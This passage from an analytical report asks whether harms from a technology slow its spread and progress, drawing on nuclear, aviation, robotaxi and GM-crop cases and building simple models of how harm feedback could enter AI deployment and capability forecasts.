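Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, kept operating in the same city. By May 2024 it was giving 50,000 paid rides a week across all its cities. In September 2026 it gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California alone (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). By then it was operating in 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

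The crash ended Cruise's service but didn't stop self-driving technology. It may still have slowed the technology, because Cruise was planning to expand quickly and Waymo lost a competitor that might have pushed it to do the same. Similarly, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 while its rivals carried on.

### Airliners

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the model within days of the second crash, and the US grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing's deliveries fell from 806 aircraft in 2018 to 380 in 2019, while Airbus's rose from 800 to 863. Airbus couldn't build enough aircraft to fill the gap, but airlines still carried more passengers in 2019 than in 2018.

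Over a longer period, accidents have helped make flying safer. Investigators publish the cause of a crash, and regulators can require a fix on every similar aircraft. For example, after an airliner and a small plane collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots of other aircraft. Arnold Barnett, an MIT researcher, estimates that the risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

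Passengers boarded flights about 4.5 billion times in 2019. At the old death rate, about 13,000 people would have died, compared with about 330 at the recent rate. Cheaper fares and rising incomes account for most of the growth in air travel, but passengers and governments might not have accepted so much flying if 13,000 people were dying each year.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004, although nobody had shown that the existing ones made people ill. A 2016 review by the US National Academies found no good evidence that genetically modified crops were riskier to health than conventional crops.

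Europeans had a recent reason to distrust food regulators. In 1996 the British government admitted, after years of saying beef was safe, that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. So harm from one technology can slow another, and a model of a single technology would leave out this effect.

The halt was limited to Europe, and the area under genetically modified crops worldwide nearly tripled between 1998 and 2004, from 28 million to 81 million hectares. In Europe the effect outlasted the halt. Since 2015 the EU has let member states ban cultivation, and more than half have done so. In 2019 European farmers grew less than 0.1% of the world's genetically modified crops, almost all of it one type of maize in Spain and Portugal. But they still feed their animals imported genetically modified soya, so Europe has restricted growing these crops much more than using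 them.

### The reactions compared

| Case | Harm | Delay | Size and length of the slowdown | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No known health effects; $1 billion clean-up | None visible, because orders had already dried up | No new approvals for about 30 years, partly for other reasons; unfinished plants took longer and cost more | United States |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 58 early deaths; 315,000 people moved | 19 months until Italy's vote | 42–56% less new construction, by Csereklyei's estimates, for 9 to more than 20 years | Worldwide, but shorter in parts of Asia |
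| Cruise, 2023 | One serious injury | 22 days to suspension, 14 months to closure | The company's whole service, permanently | One company |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019 | 346 deaths | Days after the second crash | One model for 20 months in the US; total air traffic kept growing | Worldwide, but one model |
| Genetically modified crops, from 1998 | No established harm to health | About two years after the first large imports | No approvals for five and a half years; little cultivation since | European Union |

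### What went with a lasting slowdown

Visible disasters are a poor guide to whether a technology's growth will slow. Air travel kept growing despite highly visible crashes, while Europe turned against genetically modified crops without any disaster. The availability of substitutes seems to matter more. Coal and gas plants make the same electricity as nuclear reactors, and shoppers saw no benefit in modified maize, but people who need to cross an ocean have no good alternative to flying.

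The number of permissions a technology needs also matters. A reactor needs a site, a licence and years of political support, so its opponents have many chances to stop it. A new crop variety needs approval before anyone in Europe can plant it. Nuclear power also had strong competitors and weak demand. These problems were smaller for airlines, and regulators who grounded an aircraft expected to let it fly again.

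Most uses of AI look more like air travel in these respects. Demand is growing quickly, and a company can start using a chatbot without anyone's permission. No regulator can recall a model that people have already downloaded. If one AI company has an accident, its customers can switch to another, as Cruise's passengers could switch to Waymo. Customers could also go back to having people do most of this work, as they did until recently, but people usually cost more.

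Data centres are the part of AI most like nuclear reactors, because they are large, few and need local consent, which voters have already begun to refuse. But data centres take much less time to build, and a developer can move to another county more easily than a utility could move a half-built reactor. Officials can also refuse to allow AI in hospitals and schools. AI has rivals, such as publishers and the professions it threatens, but many of the firms that might lobby against it are also buying it, and governments worry about falling behind China. Lasting slowdowns therefore seem more likely in particular places and uses than across AI as a whole, although five cases are too few to be confident.

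### The accidents nobody remembers

These cases are also a biased sample, because people remember accidents that led to a reaction. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union. The explosion ranks above Three Mile Island on the international scale of nuclear accidents, but it happened at a military site, got little press coverage and had no visible effect on nuclear power. In 1975 the Banqiao dam in China collapsed and killed tens of thousands of people. China still went on to build more hydroelectric dams than any other country.

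Near misses are even easier to forget. The type of valve that failed at Three Mile Island had failed at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier. Engineers there asked for a warning to similar plants, but bureaucracy kept it from going out.

The International Nuclear Event Scale dates from 1990, and its database includes only a few spectacular accidents from before then. A modeller who averaged the reactions to well-known accidents would therefore overestimate the reaction to the next one. Starting from a list of harms suggests a weaker reaction. Csereklyei tested the three publicly known accidents between 1965 and Fukushima that rank at level 5 or above. Chernobyl slowed construction worldwide, Three Mile Island did so mainly in the United States, and the 1969 accident at Lucens in Switzerland, which has the same rating as Three Mile Island, had no negative effect on construction worldwide.

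## Do harms that slow deployment also slow capability?

Harm can slow deployment almost at once. The lost income slows the developer's research only if it leaves the developer with less computing power, which probably takes two years or more. That is too slow to affect forecasts of what AI will be able to do in 2027. But governments can restrict training directly, and an accident inside a laboratory can stop research within days.

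### From lost sales to research

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes AI companies' growth as a flywheel: revenue pays for more compute, and the better models that result bring in more revenue. Harm could slow this cycle at several points.

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports on the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026. The company's revenue in the first half of the year was $16.28 billion, and about 80% of it came from businesses that pay according to use. Many of these customers' contracts let them cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

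Investors can change their minds just as fast, because they are paying mostly for future sales. InterCapital, an investment firm, put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion, about twenty times its annualised revenue of $47 billion in late May. But a fall in valuation affects research only when the company next needs to raise money.

Compute takes much longer to adjust. Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing and must pay for much of it even if its customers use very little. If sales fell, most of the chips it has already ordered would still arrive.

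Less compute would then slow research, though less than proportionally. Researchers need chips to test ideas as well as to train the final model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour, including work done by AI, stays the same, 10% less research compute slows software progress by about 5%, and halving the compute slows it by 27%.

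Companies can also learn from how people use their products. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will use up the stock of good public text between 2026 and 2032, which would make records of real use more valuable. Outsiders can't tell how much research depends on these records, because companies don't publish that information.

The delays below are rough judgements, not measurements.

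| Link | Likely delay | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harm reduces sales | Days to six months | Many customers can leave without notice |
| Lower sales leave less money for research | 6 to 18 months | Companies have cash and can raise more |
| Less money means less compute | 1 to 3 years | Companies order compute far in advance |
| Less compute slows progress | 3 to 12 months | Experiments and training runs take time |
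| Fewer users provide less data, which slows progress | 3 to 12 months | The data would have gone into the next models |

The first four delays add up to about two to six years. Managers who expect trouble can shorten the total by signing fewer new contracts, but that only affects chips that would have arrived later.

### Research with unreleased models

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on the company's models, compute and use of AI. METR warns in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative.

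The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if they include other companies' models.

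Applying METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration to the extra 0.9 gives

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

which is the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues used to move their forecast to 2027. One version of their calculation also assumes that the speed-up was only 1.2-fold in May, so AI's contribution would have grown quickly in six months.

Progress doubled during a bad year for AI harms, and Anthropic's sales growth slowed. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% in three months. Mowshowitz calls this disappointing by the company's standards and mostly blames unpopular models and strong competition, not harm. Still, slower sales growth didn't prevent faster research in the same months, though this is a mild test because sales were still growing very fast.

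Researchers can also benefit from a model before any customer does. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear when unreleased models are included.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot in which researchers randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. If an accident had delayed the release of Fable 5, Anthropic's own staff could still have used it. The pilot covered only one task, so the gain in other research could be larger or smaller.

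Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than twofold. Capability grows through better software and larger training runs. To make overall progress twice as fast, software has to improve three times as fast if it produced half of earlier progress, or two and a half times as fast if it produced two-thirds. Researchers also need compute to test ideas. In a simple model that gives labour and compute equal weight, a threefold speed-up with the same compute requires nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra suggests that the gain in labour may now be about tenfold.

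Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold, but such reports can be badly wrong. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Later models are much better, but the trial is still a reason to treat the twelvefold figure with caution.

Anthropic could also pay for research for some time without revenue from customers. Mowshowitz reports that the company still has $131 billion in cash. According to Kahn, it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026. At that rate, its cash would last more than six years.

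Losing customers might even speed up research at first. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the same six months. If every customer left and it could move all of that spending to research, research compute would rise by about 25%, and software progress by about 10% under Greenblatt's formula. This could not last, because the company would have no income.

### When the link is stronger

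Anthropic's past spending understates what it will owe. Kahn puts its total compute commitments at up to $750 billion, including deals to lease chips. If it paid this evenly over ten years, a period chosen only for illustration, it would owe $75 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue is equivalent to about $67 billion a year, so it would need to grow just to pay for its compute. If a scandal drove away half its customers and sales then stayed flat, it would bring in about $34 billion a year, $41 billion less than its compute bill, before paying any staff. Its $131 billion would cover that gap for about three years.

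Research might therefore hardly change while the money lasted, then shrink quickly when the company could no longer pay its suppliers or find new investors. But if the company's customers switched to OpenAI or Google, they would pay for research there. Lost sales would slow the whole industry's research only if people used less AI overall.

Economists disagree with METR about how much of the recent acceleration came from compute. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to give them more compute, and that after allowing for this, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. If so, research depends more on money than METR's figure suggests. Tadepalli concludes that governments should prefer rules that limit research compute. A rule that halved research compute would not directly affect customers, but under Greenblatt's formula it would slow software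 progress by 27%.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is less sure that compute will be a bottleneck. Davidson thinks extra labour has already roughly doubled progress without hitting a bottleneck, which rules out the strongest claims about one, but that a compute shortage could still matter later. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, so a company that couldn't afford those runs would miss improvements that no amount of AI labour could replace.

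Accidents inside laboratories can lead to restrictions, such as OpenAI's two-week training pause, that slow research without any of the delays in the table. These restrictions matter more as AI does more of the research. If AI multiplies labour tenfold and a company's added checks reduce that to fivefold, Greenblatt's formula gives a 32% fall in software progress. So as AI accelerates research, progress depends more on whether researchers trust their own AI, even though it depends less on customers.

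Companies can also restrict themselves because of what a model can do, before it does any harm. Anthropic has defined a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. According to Cotra, the company warns in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A threshold like this can slow research only if the company admits crossing it and then acts.

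### How closely do use and research move together?

Experts disagree about how closely capability depends on deployment, even when they leave harm aside. Sarma and colleagues separate takeoff, which is how fast capabilities improve once AI reaches human level, from diffusion, which is how fast the economy puts them to use. People who expect a gradual takeoff generally think the two are closely linked, because companies release each improvement and the world sees its effects before the next one. People who expect a rapid takeoff think laboratories could get far ahead of everyone else. Outsiders would then know little about the newest systems until a company released them, and could hardly react to harm they hadn't seen.

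METR's findings seem to favour the second view, but measurements of everyday work inside other companies point to slower progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% success. Forecasters usually define length as the time a person would need. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave a length of 26.7 hours on 1 September. OpenAI's central estimate for its own work was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and Google's was about 9 minutes, which is 177 times shorter. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

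Both sets of evidence can be right. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improved, mostly on tasks with clear answers, while Naam looked at the length of messier tasks that AI can handle. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which could be ahead of its rivals. He criticises the company for redacting METR's best evidence, which prevents outsiders from checking how large any lead is.

Naam's figures affect the estimate of how much time harms have to slow capability. If AI still struggles with messy research, companies will need more people, more money and more years to automate it. A loss of customers in 2027 could then reduce the compute available in 2030 and delay the milestone. If Lifland and colleagues are right, the milestone will arrive before the lost sales have much effect.

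### Harm that speeds AI up

Harm can increase demand for AI, most clearly in cybersecurity. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (Askayo, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic extended Glasswing, its programme for defending important computer systems, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic warned that other companies might have similarly powerful models within 6 to 12 months and might release them with weaker safeguards.

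Here, defenders turned to AI because of a danger from AI. This is weak evidence that harm increases total use, since Anthropic runs the programme and most of the expected harm hadn't happened yet. A hospital that spends more on AI defences may have less to spend on other AI tools. Demand for defence seems most likely to speed up AI in cybersecurity, where attackers improve along with the defenders.

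Safety measures can also increase spending on AI while slowing research. OpenAI's AI monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers. If it covered all of OpenAI's research and the company had a fixed number of chips, OpenAI could do about 17% less research. Under Greenblatt's formula, this would slow software progress by about 8%, even though OpenAI would use more AI per experiment than before.

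Rules could also encourage adoption by making AI easier to trust. Sarma and colleagues list liability concerns and regulatory approval among the reasons businesses may adopt AI slowly. A law that settled who pays for a mistake might therefore persuade a cautious hospital to start using AI. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Aviation grew as regulators made it safer, and corporate insurance buyers say they would pay more for protection against AI risks, but neither fact shows that an AI rule increased use.

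### When one side's caution helps another

Competition limits how much one company's reaction can delay the best AI in the world. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, and both progress at the same speed. If A pauses for two months, it stays ahead, and the best model arrives two months late. If A pauses for a year, B catches up after three months, and the best model is only three months late. One company can't delay the best model by more than its own lead unless the others also slow down.

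Anthropic uses a similar argument against stopping alone. Tom's Hardware reports that the company would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic argued that a halt by one company would change who leads but achieve nothing broader. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus the same way, and adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI. The argument suits a company that wants to keep going. OpenAI did pause some training alone, though only briefly, so rivalry doesn't make pausing alone impossible.

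Companies can also keep investing in AI when sales disappoint because they fear falling behind. Sarma and colleagues note that large technology companies may be spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI partly because a competitor getting there first would be disastrous. Such a company might keep spending through a scandal that hurt its customers, or spend more if the scandal weakened a rival.

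States have similar reasons. A government that restricts training after an accident may worry that China will overtake it, and may drop the restriction. But racing could also help China. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company built a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China could probably steal the method for training it, and perhaps the model itself. Sarma and colleagues also cite Jeffrey Ding's argument that past technological revolutions favoured the countries that spread a new technology widely, even if others invented it. On that view, a government has more to fear from rules that keep AI out of hospitals and factories than from a short delay in research.

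A reaction that covers every leading company avoids much of this problem. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not, and says collective action by companies or governments would delay it. Such action would also slow capability much sooner than lost sales would, because it would affect training directly.

### Which forecasts harm can change

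Harms can most easily change forecasts of deployment, within weeks or months for a single product and over one to five years for particular jobs or places. A forecast of AI use in hospitals in 2030 should therefore account for possible harms, but a forecast of the industry's total revenue next year probably needs only a small adjustment because customers can switch companies.

Capability forecasts depend more on the date. Lost sales are unlikely to affect a milestone in 2027. Harm could delay it mainly through a serious laboratory accident that stops research at the leading companies, a rule that limits training, or a joint pause. Any of these could delay the milestone by months or more, but none is an effect that grows steadily with the number of chatbot users, so small harms spread over millions of users would hardly change the date.

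From about 2029 onwards, slower effects have time to appear. A lasting loss of customers in 2027 could lead to fewer chips and smaller training runs, and so could voters who block data centres, even if sales don't fall. Over the decades that some forecasts cover, harms have even more time to change the outcome. In a large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that can outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

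## How could harm feedback be built into an AI forecast?

A deployment forecast that includes harm feedback needs a rule linking the harm AI has done to how fast its use grows. Since 2023, several economists have built models that connect AI's harms to its adoption. Most of these models calculate how fast a society should adopt AI, which may differ from how fast it will.

### The best path for society

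*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may be dangerous. A planner starts with a 20% belief that a disaster is coming. If it does come, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. It would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output in every sector using the new technology, and half of those sectors couldn't switch back.

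The planner learns by waiting. If μ is the believed chance that a disaster will ever happen, each quiet year lowers it:

yearly change in μ = −0.05 × μ × (1 − μ)

After 20 quiet years the 20% has fallen to about 8%. The least dangerous sectors switch first, and the others follow as the planner grows more confident. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, it takes almost 60. The faster technology spreads more slowly because its potential for damage grows along with its usefulness, and because a short delay costs little when the future is so valuable. (It does start sooner. By the paper's formula, the first sectors switch after about nine years, compared with 18 for the slower technology.)

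Acemoglu and Lensman also calculate when firms would adopt the technology on their own. Firms adopt it earlier than the planner would because they bear only part of the damage. In the paper's example, a disaster that costs society four times a sector's output costs the firm only twice its output. The firms' path is closer to a forecast than the planner's, which keeps the new technology out of every sector for at least nine years, whereas ChatGPT spread within months. But the firms' path still assumes that firms take into account a disaster decades away.

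Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes one assumption and often gets the opposite advice. In this model people discover harm only by using AI, and the more they use it, the likelier they are to notice. Take some invented numbers. AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 in each period. Using it for one period loses 0.2 on average, since 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. But a period of full use reveals whether AI is harmful, and 70% of the time the planner can go on using it safely. If the planner values the next period at 0.9 of the present one, the total is

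−0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.43

The planner should adopt AI everywhere at once and drop it if harm appears, provided adoption is easy to undo. If it is hard to undo, a planner who would otherwise have adopted AI fully should start more slowly, while a doubtful one may still try it on a small scale to learn. And if laboratories can discover the harm without public use, nobody needs to adopt early to learn about it.

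Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers extinction. Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep going as long as

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk

The right side is 10. The left side is about 6 in the United States today, because people's behaviour implies that a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. The left side rises as people get richer, and society should stop when it reaches 10. If the value of extra money falls slowly as people get richer, this takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a one in three risk of extinction. If it falls faster, society should stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, the right side is 5, which is already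 below the left side, so society should never start. Jones describes the risk figures as "completely made up".

No harm occurs before the end in Jones's model, so people react only to harm they expect. Gans's planner reacts to harm that has already appeared, which is closer to harm feedback, but the planner reacts perfectly. Gans calls the paper normative, meaning it is about what a planner ought to do. These models can still help a forecaster decide what form a reaction might take. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring AI from the most dangerous sectors until a set date. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) would have a regulator choose between releasing an algorithm at once and testing it first, then decide whether to withdraw it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) argue for a cap on a technology's growth in each period, which the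 regulator adjusts as evidence comes in.

### Simulations of how people react

Two recent models were built to describe behaviour instead. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 firms over 300 days, with a language model making each firm's decisions. An AI agent carried out office tasks such as cleaning up files and drafting emails, and the simulation turned its failures into financial losses. Firms remembered their own losses and noticed panic among others. In three runs of the market with insurance on offer, an average of 84% of firms were using AI at the end and 1.3 had gone bankrupt. In three runs of the same market without insurance, the averages were 75% and 4.3.

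In this simulation, leaving firms to bear their own losses lowered adoption by about nine percentage points. Nobody knows whether a language model playing a manager reacts to losses as a real manager would, and the researchers were testing their own proposed remedy.

*Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) models public trust and controversy about AI. Each period, people remember a fraction γ of past controversy, and that past controversy stirs up a further fraction β. If trust is held constant, controversy fades only if γ + β is below 1. With γ at 0.5 and β at 0.3, it shrinks by 20% each period, but with β at 0.6 it grows by 10%. Lai and colleagues find that whether trust recovers depends on how people remember controversy and influence one another, and that a public with high trust can be more fragile. They haven't fitted the model to data.

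### A small model

Three formulas can show how harm feedback works. D is deployment, such as hours of AI use, and starts at 1. S is the stock of harm that people still remember and react to, and starts at 0. The response to that harm, r, ranges from 0 (nobody reacts) to almost 1 (growth nearly stops).

r = S / (S + K)

next year's D = D × (2 − r)

next year's S = S / 2 + D

Without a response to harm, deployment doubles every year. Half of the remembered harm fades each year, and new use adds more. K sets how much harm people tolerate. When S equals K, r is 0.5 and deployment grows by 50% instead of 100%.

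With K = 10, there is no harm to react to in the first year, so deployment doubles to 2. The first year's use leaves a harm stock of 1, which gives a response of 1/11, or 0.09. Deployment therefore grows by 91% in the second year, to 3.8.

| Year | Harm stock at start | Response | Deployment at end | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.20 | 6.9 | 8 |
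| 4 | 5.1 | 0.34 | 11.4 | 16 |
| 5 | 9.4 | 0.48 | 17.3 | 32 |

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates. With K = 100, deployment reaches 29.2 after five years, so the feedback hardly matters. If K = 10 but people react to the harm stock from two years earlier, deployment reaches 27.5.

The result depends mostly on K and the delay, which forecasters know least about. How long people remember harm matters less. Deployment after five years would be 15.7 if they kept 90% of the harm stock each year instead of half, and 19.2 if they forgot all but the latest year's harm.

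The response depends only on the ratio of S to K, so the model can be used without measuring harm in dollars or deaths. If reactions to harm are slowing AI's growth by 10% today, K is nine times today's harm stock. If they are slowing it by 5%, K is 19 times the stock. But AI companies' revenue has been growing so fast that a forecaster can't tell whether the slowdown is 10%, 5% or zero.

If D stood for capability, the delay would have to include the time lost sales take to reduce research, which is probably two to six years. With a delay of four years or more, the feedback doesn't change the five-year result.

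### Safer systems and a halt

The basic model assumes that an hour of AI use always does the same harm. If systems get safer and harm per hour falls by a fifth each year, deployment reaches 20.1 after five years with K = 10. If harm per hour halves each year, deployment reaches 24.5. With halving, the harm stock never reaches 2, because each year's extra use roughly cancels the gain in safety, so the response stays mild.

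Reactions can also come all at once. Suppose nobody reacts until the harm stock reaches 5, and governments then forbid any growth in AI use while it is at 5 or above. Deployment doubles to 2, 4 and 8. The stock is then 5.25, so growth stops, and deployment is still 8 after five years. That adds 8 units of harm a year, so the stock climbs towards 16. The halt would be permanent unless systems became about 70% less harmful per use.

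If the threshold were 6, deployment would reach 16 before the halt, and if it were 11, deployment would be 32 after five years. All of these paths are identical for the first three years, so a forecaster who had watched AI use double three times could not tell which one the world was on.

| Version (K = 10 unless stated) | Deployment after five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 32 | 1,024 |
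| K = 100 | 29.2 | 275 |
| Two-year delay | 27.5 | 123 |
| Harm per use halves each year | 24.5 | 558 |
| Harm per use falls by a fifth each year | 20.1 | 123 |
| Basic model | 17.3 | 50 |
| Halt when the harm stock reaches 5 (no K) | 8 | 8 |

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, combines a limit on risk with improving safety for one danger, the loss of human control over AI. A regulator caps the risk of catastrophe at roughly 1% a month, and no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, since a rival would otherwise catch up. Without further safety research, the strongest model in Gan's scenario would pose 57 times the permitted risk, so researchers have to halve the risk nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company puts all its computing power into safety, for a total of about 17 of the 30 months available.

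The whole calculation depends on how quickly safety research reduces danger. Nobody has measured this, and Gan fits it to the AI Futures Project's judgements. The small model's results also depend heavily on how fast harm per use falls, which nobody has measured either.

### The climate lessons applied

Critics of climate damage functions would find much to complain about in the small model.

The formula's form is arbitrary. Another formula, r = 1 − e^(−S/K), is just as reasonable and gives almost identical results while harm is small. With K = 10, deployment is 3.81 with this formula and 3.82 with the original after two years, 15.1 and 17.3 after five years, and 22 and 50 after ten. In the long run, the original formula also turns exponential growth into linear growth of about K/2 a year. Neither formula can make AI use fall, although real reactions can, as when Character.AI barred users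 under 18 from its main feature.

Extrapolation is just as risky here as in climate models. After two years, deployment is only 4% higher with K = 100 than with K = 10, a gap too small for any adoption survey to detect. After ten years, deployment is more than five times higher. A forecaster who chose K to fit the first two years of data could therefore get almost any ten-year forecast.

A model also has to treat lost growth as either permanent or temporary, and this one treats it as permanent. If AI stopped causing harm after the fifth year, deployment would resume doubling once people had forgotten the earlier harm, but it would stay at least 46% below the path without feedback. A modeller could instead multiply the year's potential use by 1 − r, so that users came back as the harm faded. The temporary version suits New York City's schools, which soon lifted their first block on ChatGPT.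 The permanent version suits firms that put off AI projects year after year because they can't insure them.

This model leaves out rare disasters. If there is a 5% chance each year of an accident that stops growth for the rest of the five years, and no other feedback, average deployment after five years drops from 32 to 26.1. But there is a 77% chance that no accident happens and deployment reaches 32, so the average matches none of the possible outcomes. If the yearly chance is 1%, the average is 30.7. Since nobody knows the probability, it seems better to report the disaster separately, as with climate tipping points. A more realistic model would also make severe accidents more likely as use grows, as one of the climate models that Naumann-Woleske reviews does for warming.

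Leaving harms out of the stock affects the forecast only if people react to them. Suppose the stock counts only the incidents in a database, but people react equally strongly to other harms, such as pupils learning less or data centres raising electricity bills. The real stock is then twice the counted one. This has the same effect as halving K to 5, and deployment after five years is 12.6 instead of 17.3. A forecaster who estimated K from past reactions would already have allowed for the uncounted harms, provided that they kept growing at the same rate as the counted ones.

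A modeller can also count the effect of harm twice. The model starts with no harm stock, but if deployment has been doubling for years, the stock at the start is about two-thirds of a year's harm. With K = 10, people's reactions to that stock are already cutting growth by about 6%, and the observed doubling includes that cut. Only further increases in the response should change the forecast.

The model includes adaptation, both as fading harm and as safer systems, but assumes that it takes no resources. Real safety work takes money and computing power. Suppose that halving harm per use every year reduces each year's growth by a tenth. With K = 10, the safety work keeps deployment lower than in the basic model for four years, but deployment is higher in the fifth, at 19.5 compared with 17.3. Whether safety rules appear to slow AI or speed it up therefore depends on how far ahead the forecast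 looks.

### Adding harm to GATE

GATE, Epoch AI's economic model, tracks seven quantities over time, including capital, the stock of chips and the efficiency of software, but it has no harm stock. A harm stock would be an eighth, and it could grow with the computing power the economy uses to run AI and fade at a rate the user chooses.

The harm could then affect the loop in several places. For the direct cost channel, a modeller could subtract a share of output, as DICE does for climate damage. That would leave less to invest in AI.

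For the response channel, the modeller could separate the tasks AI can do from the tasks people let it do. If AI can do 55% of tasks and the response is 0.2, meaning people block a fifth of those tasks, AI would do only 44%. The economy would then produce less and invest less in chips, so AI would take longer to become capable of further tasks.

Harm could also affect investment directly. A modeller could make the hardware tax or training cap in *GATE* depend on the harm stock. *GATE* also has an optional setting that makes the planner underrate research by dividing the apparent effect of research by a number the user chooses. That number could rise with harm to represent investors losing confidence, though this would affect only research, not chip purchases.

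The main obstacle is that GATE's planner has perfect foresight, so it would anticipate the public reaction and hold back before any harm had happened. The research setting avoids this problem because its planner makes one plan based on mistaken beliefs and never revises it. A modeller could do the same for harm, but then investors would never learn from accidents. It would be better to have the planner make a new plan every year while ignoring reactions that haven't happened yet. That would be closer to how companies behave, but harder to compute.

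GATE has an optional uncertainty setting in which the planner doesn't know whether automation will stop before it is complete. The stopping point could represent a legal limit, so this setting provides part of what harm feedback needs. But the user sets the probability of stopping at the start, and the planner revises it only on seeing how far automation gets. Harm feedback would require the probability of a legal limit to rise with harm.

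GATE already has uncertain inputs, and a harm term would add two more, K and the delay. The result could therefore suggest how a reaction might spread through the economy, but not how many years it would add to the timeline.

### Lighter options

The simplest way to allow for harm without rebuilding a model is to write scenario branches. *AI 2027*, for example, could have a branch that starts with a harm readers would recognise, such as a cyberattack by an AI agent that shuts down a power grid for a week. Each branch needs a date for the harm, a reaction to it and a probability. Branches are easy to understand and can include politics that no formula would capture. But a forecast can include only a few, and readers tend to remember the story and forget its probability.

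Another way is to combine a conditional forecast with a probability of slowdown. A forecaster can capture most of the effect of feedback by making that probability depend on how fast AI spreads. Suppose AI use would be equally likely to grow fast or slowly if nobody intervened, and the overall chance of a slowdown is 30%.

| | Fast growth, no slowdown | Slow growth, no slowdown | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
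| Same 30% chance on both paths | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| 50% chance if growth is fast, 10% if slow | 25% | 45% | 30% |

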